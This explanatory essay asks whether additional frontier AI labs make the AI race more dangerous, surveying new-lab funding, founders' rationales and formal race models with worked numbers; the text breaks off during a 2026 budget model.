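# Do more frontier AI labs make the race more dangerous?

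## The new labs and what each one adds

Frontier AI labs are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI systems at a given time. For a while after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a handful of them seemed to have little competition, because few others could pay for the chips and staff. Since 2024, investors have put tens of billions of dollars into new companies that hope to join them, including many with no product and some with no plan for one. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether each new lab makes the outcome better or worse.

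More labs could make the race more dangerous. A lab that fears losing has a reason to test less and release sooner, and each additional lab is another place from which methods and models can leak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and he called on companies and governments to coordinate (Singh 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). But rival labs could also limit one another's power. A company with the only highly capable systems would face little pressure from customers, who could not take their business elsewhere, and governments would have to deal with it on its own terms. Both effects can occur at once, so whether a particular lab makes the race more dangerous depends on how much haste and leakage it adds and how much it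 limits the power of the others.

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A lab is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models, and a contender is a lab with the money, staff and stated aim to reach the frontier, whether or not it has done so. The press uses "neolab" to mean a heavily funded new research lab, usually one that well-known researchers start before they have anything to sell. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that labs use to train and run models.

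Race dynamics are the pressure on each lab to go faster or take less care because rivals might get there first. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the lab that first had it to others. It can happen when staff change jobs, when a lab publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it (open weights), or when a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. A lab can pace itself alone, or a common rule can limit the speed of all labs at once. Many labs also publish a safety framework, a policy on which precautions they take at each level of capability. Theorists who model races look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. A race can settle into an equilibrium that every party dislikes. Concentration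 of power means that one or a few organisations control the most capable AI and the influence that comes with it.

### Who is in the field

Five American companies have trained models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Philenews' *Αυτές είναι οι 50 πιο επιδραστικές εταιρείες Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στον κόσμο*, a Greek account of Forbes' 2026 list of fifty promising private AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have raised $242.6 billion, about 80 per cent of the total for all fifty. Anthropic began as a breakaway from OpenAI, and investors now value it more highly. It was reportedly aiming for a market value of $1.5 trillion in its November 2026 share offering, against $1.3 trillion for OpenAI in a recent private round, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*.

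China's labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight Qwen models have more than 200,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. New companies are splitting off in China too. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, left Alibaba in March 2026 and registered Yuyong (语用科技) in Shanghai in May. By August it was valued at about $2 billion, with no product or revenue. 虎嗅's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists at least nine companies worldwide that passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of being founded in 2026, though some of them make robots or robot hands and are not trying to build frontier models. Europe's best-known general-purpose lab is Mistral, a French company that sells open-weight models to firms such as Cisco and to European public bodies, which value its local roots.

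Counts of the neolabs range from ten to 119. The Economist, as cited by Singh, counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives more than 40 labs and $40 billion. Radical invests in several of these companies and has an interest in a large figure, but Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counted 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of its report. The Israeli fund VC Cafe listed ten labs, whose latest large rounds came to about $11.6 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

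Most of the gap comes from definitions. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, where a company can succeed without training a leading general model. Radical's narrower figure is more useful for judging the race to the frontier. It puts the neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, a little under 4 per cent of the nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. The six best-funded candidates, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs, have together raised a similar amount, roughly $18 billion. So if a headline reports a hundred new AI labs, perhaps a dozen are new contenders for the frontier, and those are much smaller than the companies they are trying to catch.

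### Why founders said the field needed one more lab

The best-known labs each began with a claim that another lab would help. In 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that AI was almost certain to be developed anyway, and that someone other than Google should get there first. That December they launched OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, arguing that a lab that didn't need to earn a return could put the public good ahead of its own interests.

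Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has since argued that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, spoke in spring 2023 of creating a third option alongside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership, and announced xAI that July. He argued that an AI that aimed to understand the universe would have reason to keep humanity around.

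Sutskever stayed at OpenAI longest. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, he and Altman fell out over how fast to develop the models and the company's turn towards profit. Sutskever took part in Altman's brief removal in 2023. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company describes superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as its "one goal and one product". According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, the founders wanted to build a safe superintelligence that no commercial interest could compromise.

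OpenAI's founders meant it as the responsible alternative to Google. Within nine years, two of its co-founders and a group of its senior staff had started three more labs, each in part as a responsible alternative to OpenAI. This suggests that founders' intentions are a poor guide to a lab's conduct once investors want a return, though it doesn't prove that the later founders were wrong about OpenAI or that their own labs will go the same way. Globes already reports talk that some of SSI's backers are pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

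### What the world would look like without the lab

A lab's effect on risk is the difference between the risk with the lab and the risk had nobody founded it. People often compare the present with the day before the founding instead, but without the lab, its staff would still have worked somewhere and some of its money would have gone elsewhere. Four cases cover most of what can happen, and a real lab is usually a mix of them.

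A new lab may bring new money into the field. Total spending then rises, more people run more experiments, and progress speeds up unless the extra work is useless. At first sight, the neolab boom fits this case. Radical calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, and that the neolabs raised about seven times as much in a single recent year.

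A lab has to turn its money into compute before it can train anything, and the new labs' effect on compute is less clear. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, is also the most active strategic investor in the neolabs, a pattern described in Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*. It put $5 billion into SSI in July 2026, and Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* points out that much of the sum will return to Nvidia as chip purchases, so Nvidia is in effect paying for a customer. Nvidia has also announced at least one gigawatt of its next-generation systems for Thinking Machines, the lab Mira Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer. (Labs measure large amounts of compute by the electricity it draws.) If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a gigawatt for Thinking Machines is a gigawatt that OpenAI or Google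 cannot have that year. The new lab then changes who holds the chips but not how many there are, at least until chipmakers respond to the extra orders by building more capacity. Radical itself says the real constraint on neolabs is now guaranteed access to compute over several years rather than capital.

One argument is that new labs slow the field. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and rivals spread the available funds over many projects. They also lower the profit that any one lab can expect, and so the amount investors will put into it. The usual historical example is Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly that could afford to support it, which produced much of the progress in information technology. The argument works where investors have a fixed budget for AI. It doesn't fit the years since 2024 well, because funding for the leaders and the newcomers has risen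 together. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's money came because Anthropic existed, and knowing this would settle a good part of the dispute.

In the second case, new labs divide a fixed pool of staff and chips. More than 20 researchers left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large projects within a few weeks to join Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to automate scientific research, according to OODA Loop's *Top A.I. Researchers Leave OpenAI, Google and Meta for New Start-Up*. Radical finds more than 40 neolab founders who came from DeepMind alone. People also go back to the large labs. Thinking Machines lost two of its founders to OpenAI in January 2026 and another to Meta in October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. People take what they know in both directions, which is a separate source of risk.

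Some neolabs do enlarge the frontier workforce. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models on less data, avoids famous researchers and recruits people who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm. Its first 11 employees included a high-school student. Universities lose people as a result. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist who has himself raised $50 million for a neolab, told the Journal he had not seen so much turnover in a decade in academia. Ordinary startups lose people too, because they can't match the large labs' pay or, as Radical Ventures says in another post, the neolabs' focus on research. So a lab that seems only to divide the frontier workforce may also be drawing new people into it.

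### If somebody else would have done it

In the third case, the one founders like best, another lab would have taken the newcomer's place anyway. The number of contenders stays the same, so the newcomer's effect on the danger depends on whether it behaves better than the lab it displaced and whether it arrived sooner than that lab would have.

A little arithmetic shows how much weight this claim has to bear. Let q be the probability that, without the lab, another would have filled its place. Let E be the extra risk from one more contender, D the change in risk from having this lab instead of the one that would have come (negative if this one is more careful), and H the extra risk from its earlier arrival. Then

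change in risk = (1 − q) × E + q × (D + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that an extra contender adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, that a careful lab takes off 1 point compared with the lab that would otherwise have taken its place, and that arriving early adds half a point. Let q be the probability that somebody else would have started a lab anyway. If q is 0.9, the expected change in risk is 0.2 − 0.45, so the careful lab lowers the risk by a quarter of a point. If q is 0.5, the change is 1 − 0.25, so the same lab, behaving just as well, raises the risk by three quarters of a point. The break-even is at 0.8. On these numbers, a founder has to be at least 80 per cent sure that somebody else would have done it, and founders are poorly placed to judge because that belief justifies what they already want to do.

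The claim is also stronger for some labs than for others. After ChatGPT, somebody was very likely to found another well-funded language-model company. In 2015 it was much less obvious that anyone besides Google would spend heavily on general AI, and OpenAI's success is part of the reason that so many did later. Radical calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a neolab. A lab can therefore help to create the rivals that its founders assumed were inevitable, and a full account would attribute some of those rivals' effects to that lab.

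### If the lab takes another road, or never arrives

A fourth possibility is that the newcomer never becomes a serious rival. Many neolabs are betting that today's language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, will reach a limit. Radical groups these labs by the alternative they pursue. Some build world models, which predict the next state of an environment from video or sensor data. Others rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions in a simulator, or on continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after training. Others want to build systems that improve their own design.

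In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when six of the richest neolabs would first have a frontier model. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly placed it in that class. The sums in the table come from FutureSearch, except Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion first round, which comes from the Financial Times via AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The dates in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

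| Lab and founder | Raised | Forecast compute, end of 2028 | Forecast first frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | about $8bn | 0.29 GW | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | about $4.6bn | 0.12 GW | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | over $2bn | 0.9 GW | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
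| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1bn | 0.16 GW | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | $1.2bn | 0.21 GW | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | about $1bn | 0.028 GW | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious. The evidence so far supports this. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, entered one widely used index in thirteenth place, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on it when the fifth-best model scored 54. The best-supplied neolab can expect about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI is building towards. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) made the same point a year earlier, arguing that frontier work demands enormous compute, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, which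 all favour companies like Google, Microsoft and Meta. Ashu Garg, a venture investor at Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only slightly better than what exists, and therefore not to matter.

The new labs may not be too late to matter. FutureSearch expects superhuman capabilities around 2031, which is also the year of its central forecasts for SSI and Reflection. Its range for SSI implies about a one-in-ten chance of a frontier model by November 2027, and that early possibility matters more than the median when judging danger. FutureSearch also admits that its measure, a leaderboard for text models, would barely register success at AMI, where LeCun is building something else.

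A lab that misses the frontier can still affect the race by publishing weights or finding a method that a richer company copies. If it fails, its staff and ideas are likely to end up inside a larger lab, which Radical treats as the normal outcome for this kind of investment. In the meantime, it uses chips that the leaders don't have. Each of these effects could speed up the race or slow it down. For example, a failed lab may have kept good researchers away from the leading models for three years, or it may have funded the discovery that its buyer needed.

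### Does splitting a lab in two speed things up?

When a group leaves a lab to found another, the usual worry is that people who used to cooperate will now compete, and so hurry towards transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution). Safety research elsewhere would not speed up to match, and capability work would crowd out safety work inside each lab. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, sets out this argument and five considerations against it. One is that the rival lab would have been founded anyway, which the arithmetic above addresses.

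Another argument is that splitting researchers between labs lowers productivity. Two labs have to build two sets of tools, write two sets of training software and repeat each other's failed experiments. The post gives the extreme case, in which every researcher works alone and very little gets done. Division must start to slow the work at some point between one lab and a thousand, but two labs need not be past that point. Anthropic's rise makes a large loss seem unlikely, though we can't know what an undivided OpenAI would have achieved with the same people. The effect should be largest for small teams and for work that needs a single enormous training run, and smaller for a lab so big that its departments hardly communicate.

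Labs may also compete on safety, to prepare for regulation or to attract researchers who care about it. SSI's appeal to recruits rests on its focus on safety. Outsiders can see how capable a model is within days of its release, but they can hardly see how safe it is. Tests can expose a fault, as Singh notes, but they cannot show that no serious fault remains. When buyers cannot observe a quality, companies competing on it tend to advertise it rather than improve it. Competing on safety works better for attracting researchers, because they see how a lab operates once they join and can leave.

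The post's author also suspects that rivalry speeds up engineering, such as making a known kind of model larger, but slows down lucky discovery. If that is right, a split is more dangerous when existing methods are enough to reach transformative AI than when a breakthrough is still needed. The neolabs partly support this idea, since many of their founders left large labs because commercial rivalry had narrowed research there to scaling. But the founders then used the split to fund the neglected research. Sutskever has said that AI is returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling up. So a split may speed up work on existing methods and also start work on new ones, and the second effect could be more dangerous if the new methods lead to transformative AI sooner.

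Finally, competition leads labs to stop publishing their methods earlier than they otherwise would, so the rest of the world falls further behind. That would hold back weaker contenders but also make the leaders harder to watch. A new lab's effect on secrecy depends on its strategy. SSI publishes almost nothing, while Reflection aims to release open weights and compete with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. A wave of new labs that includes both kinds won't necessarily make the field more secretive overall.

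The post's author ends by asking whether anyone has studied the question properly, and expects that research on ordinary companies could help with the points about productivity and discovery. Formal models of AI races do cover the effect of adding a competitor, but the results depend on the models' assumptions.

### Would a world without Anthropic race less?

Anthropic is the hard case because its founders split from OpenAI and justified the split on safety grounds. A common way to test that justification is to ask whether humanity would be safer if OpenAI absorbed Anthropic tomorrow.

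Those who say no trust Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's, and they think the race would go on at the same pace because Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs would still be in it. Some of them had opposed Anthropic's founding and changed their minds. The same people might answer differently if Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought both OpenAI and Anthropic. That would remove two racers instead of one. Alphabet also has other income, so it has less need of quick AI advances, and they think it guards its secrets better. On this reasoning, founding OpenAI was a mistake but founding Anthropic was not, because the race already existed by 2021.

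The reply is that without Anthropic there would still have been a race in 2026, but it would have been easier to end. Ending the race means removing every leading company from it, by law, merger or failure, and each additional company makes that harder. A counter-reply is that the size of the companies matters as well as their number. If Anthropic's people and money had stayed inside OpenAI, regulators would now face one larger opponent instead of two smaller ones, and the larger one might be harder to stop.

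Another argument is that each additional lab weakens the incentive to pay for safety research. Suppose a piece of research would cost a lab 4 units and be worth 10 to whichever lab finishes first, and all labs have equal chances. With two labs, the expected benefit to each is 5, so paying for the research makes sense. With three, it is 3.3, and no lab would pay for it alone. Going from three labs to two therefore raises each one's stake in a good result by half, and two labs can also reach an agreement more easily than three. This calculation doesn't account for a lab that values a good outcome whoever wins, and Anthropic's defenders say it is such a lab. The example also leaves out the other labs in the race. Going from seven labs to six raises each one's share only from 14 to 17 per cent.

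Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how many labs were in the race. People who think OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set the pace will see Anthropic's absence as a large change. Those who think the leaders are racing because of xAI and China will see almost no change, and will worry most about the lab least willing to make a deal. xAI's place is also in doubt. By 2026 all of Musk's co-founders there had left, and observers disagreed over whether the company was three months behind the leaders or seven. If it had dropped out, selling it to a stronger rival could speed up the race, because its enormous stock of chips would pass to people better able to use them.

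## How extra competitors change the risk in the original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models an AI race simply enough to calculate how much danger one more lab adds. Several later models start from this one. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

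Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much ground as the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 6, it gains only a sixth of that gap.

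### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same choice. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

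To find s, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon) while the others stay put. It now beats a rival that would have finished less than ε ahead, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With capabilities spread evenly, that figure is the same however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the team gains ε × se/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

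se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the risk is 50 per cent, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and the risk is 80 per cent.

In this model, extra rivals reduce the harm a team expects from cutting corners, without increasing the benefit. A team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team with four rivals expects to win one time in five. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) enter the formula only as the product en. Going from four teams to five raises en by a quarter, so the risk would stay the same only if the fifth team's arrival also reduced every team's enmity by a fifth, for example from 1 to 0.8. That would be a large effect for one lab to have.

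### When each team knows its own strength

A lab usually has some idea how good it is. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it weighs the same gain and cost using its own chance of being the strongest, (x/μ)^(n − 1). The equilibrium safety is

s(x) = x/T, where T = 1 + e(n − 1)

and a team with a capability above T takes no risk at all. Weak teams gamble because they would otherwise almost certainly lose, while strong teams can afford to be careful. The strongest team still wins. If μ is below T, even the strongest possible team gambles, and the risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)T). If μ is above T, the risk is T^n/((n + 1)μ^n).

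At an enmity of 0.5, T is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. When μ is 1, the risk is 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. When μ is 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, so the extra teams make the race safer.

Each team is more likely to gamble when there are more competitors. With μ at 6, a team gambles if its capability is in the bottom quarter of the range when there are two teams, or the bottom half when there are five. But a gambler can win only if every team is below this threshold. The chance of that is (1/4)², or 6.3 per cent, with two teams and (1/2)⁵, or 3.1 per cent, with five. The best of five such teams also tends to be nearer the threshold than the best of two, so when a gambler wins, the average risk of disaster is a sixth instead of a third.

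Adding teams reduces the risk only up to a point. With the same parameter values, the risk is lowest with five teams. With ten it is 3.8 per cent, higher than with two, and with twenty it is 46 per cent because even the strongest possible team takes risks. Extra teams also help only where the danger is already low. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, the value at which the risk is about 5 per cent.

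Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually lowers the risk. Dividing them would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams didn't remember each other's capabilities. That last condition is hard to meet when senior staff leave a lab to found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did.

### When everyone can see the gap

Suppose now that all capabilities are public, and let Δ (delta) be the strongest team's lead over the second strongest. The leader always wins, but it has to limit its safety level, s, to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up concedes as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that, or total safety if its lead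 is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it catches up and wins or concedes, so it gains nothing by trying.

Extra teams raise the risk here because they narrow the lead. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. The table gives the risk of disaster with two and five teams in all three cases, calculated from the formulas.

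| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 2.1% → 0.5% | 8.1% → 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true. In their model, ignorance is never worse than knowledge. Either public or private information can be safer, and public is safer in the middle row. Real labs lie somewhere between the last two columns, since outsiders can rank released models but not the newer systems that labs keep to themselves.

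When capabilities are public, only the top two teams affect the risk. A fifth team that drew its capability from the same range as the other four would have a two-in-five chance of ranking first or second. The neolabs start well behind the leaders, and a lab that far behind would not change this risk. If the leaders can't see how weak the newcomer is, though, they may still respond to it.

### When luck decides part of the race

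In the original model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed this for a race between two states by adding a number m, the decisiveness of the race, which sets how reliably the leader wins. At m = 0 each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.2 in the final score gives the leader a 55 per cent chance at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

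States that learn they are far apart in strength compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is strong only when a small advantage is likely to decide the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and safer when it is below. So the original information hazard, at least when comparing public with private information, holds only in highly decisive races. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own strength.

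The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Public missile counts might have prevented that race. The Soviet satellite launch of October 1957 had the opposite effect because it publicly showed that the two sides were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make both effects plausible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it.

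Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when developers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. On that view, a neolab looking for a different route to general intelligence has little to gain from skipping precautions, because the outcome will depend mostly on luck. A lab scaling up the same kind of model as OpenAI and Google has more to gain. But the researchers' race model has only two racers, so it can't show directly what a third would do.

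### One reckless developer is enough

Companies may not calculate equilibria at all. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, an approach known as evolutionary game theory. Their developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses its gains. (The paper uses s for this speed.)

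When the prize is close and large, the developers as a group do better by all being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, because an unsafe group reaches the prize v times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is higher still. With two teams, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Across the two cases, the unsafe developer gets three times as much before the risk of losing it, and gets it sooner, so the threshold for imitation is 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (v = 1.5), the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the developers would be better off safe but become unsafe anyway.

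With N teams, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(NHv), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The upper threshold rises to 0.88 with three teams, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. If each developer had a one in ten chance of being unsafe, a group of two would have a 19 per cent chance of including an unsafe one, and a group of five would have a 41 per cent chance. The first few extra teams add most of the risk, so the third team adds more than the tenth.

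The evolutionary model seems to contradict the finding that extra teams can lower the risk, but the two models differ in who tends to win. When skill matters most, a larger field is more likely to contain a team strong enough to take precautions and still win. In the evolutionary model, all developers are equally able and the unsafe ones are faster, so a larger field is more likely to produce an unsafe winner. Anyone who argues that a new lab makes the race safer by adding skill is therefore assuming that skill matters much more than haste.

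The evolutionary model's measure of a good outcome is the developers' total payoff, which excludes effects on everybody else. When p is below 0.33, unsafe development gives the developers the highest total payoff. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback harms the other racers, and the results hardly changed when the prize was close. When the prize is far off, developers depend on what they earn in each round, and safe behaviour usually spreads.

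Safe development can also be a stable outcome. In the two-company game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, there is one equilibrium where both are safe and another where both are unsafe when the maximum setback risk is between about 0.52 and 0.92. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this kind to more than two companies.

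In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) questioned the assumption that all developers have the same number of rivals. They simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers. On a grid, where everyone had the same number of rivals, little changed. In networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell in almost all conditions. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole population through a small minority of its members. That is encouraging because a handful of companies have most of the money in AI, but the frontier has far fewer developers than the simulations.

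### How much depends on the simplifications

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes its advice depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models. Some of the model's simplifications affect its results about the number of labs more than others.

The original model assumes that a single winner takes everything, which may make losing look worse than it is. Companies can share markets, and they could agree to share the gains. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the winner gives away half, and the firms regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5 per cent of its original level. With five teams, no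 information, and μ and e at 1, this reduces the risk from 80 to 68 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent for two teams without a pledge.

In the original model, only the winner's AI can go wrong, which makes extra labs look safer than they are. If losers also test or deploy dangerous systems, their precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety then falls, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own choices. With no information, maximum enmity and two racers whose precautions count equally, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions count. A field where several labs deploy powerful models at once is closer to this version than to the original. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more labs make each one race harder, provided that the total danger from the industry doesn't depend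 on the number of labs.

The original race happens in one step, so nobody can respond to a rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a wide gap between the racers makes disaster more likely when enmity is high and less likely when it is low. So a well-funded newcomer far behind the leaders could be harmless or dangerous, depending on how much it minds losing.

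Equal enmity describes the labs poorly, because their founders disagree about how bad it would be for a rival to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues look at a related difference, in how much each state minds a disaster. A state that minds a great deal takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing another careful one. A careless newcomer could therefore do more harm than its own chance of winning suggests, by making careful labs less careful. A careful newcomer would help less if it, too, took fewer precautions when racing careless labs.

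In the original model, nobody learns anything about safety during the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula in which the chance that a system is safe after τ years is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ were 0.2 a year, the chance would be 45 per cent after three years and 33 per cent after two. An extra lab that shortened the race from three years to two would then do harm even if no lab changed its precautions. The paper states that its main result also holds with more than two racers, but leaves the formal treatment to later work. Faster safety research may not end a race. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing remains an equilibrium when danger rises linearly with capability, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

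## What the 2026 models add: budgets, prizes and shared danger

The original race model leaves out money. Precautions slow teams down, but teams never have to choose between spending on chips and on safety research, and a new team takes no resources from the others. Two economic models from 2026 include the choice between chips and safety. In both, more labs usually make the race more dangerous, but how much more depends on where a new lab's money and chips come from.

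### One budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

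If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well stay and try to win. This could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

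*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a more extreme version of this. In its model, each racer bears the same loss from a catastrophe whatever it does, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't change when anyone deploys. In the budget model, a firm can still lower the risk by spending more on safety.

An example simpler than the published model gives the same pattern. Suppose n labs have equal budgets, and each spends a share a of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A lab's chance of arriving first is proportional to its spending on speed. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability a. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every lab 1. Let b be each lab's budget, in units where a lab spending all of it on speed would reach AGI at a rate b times its discount rate.

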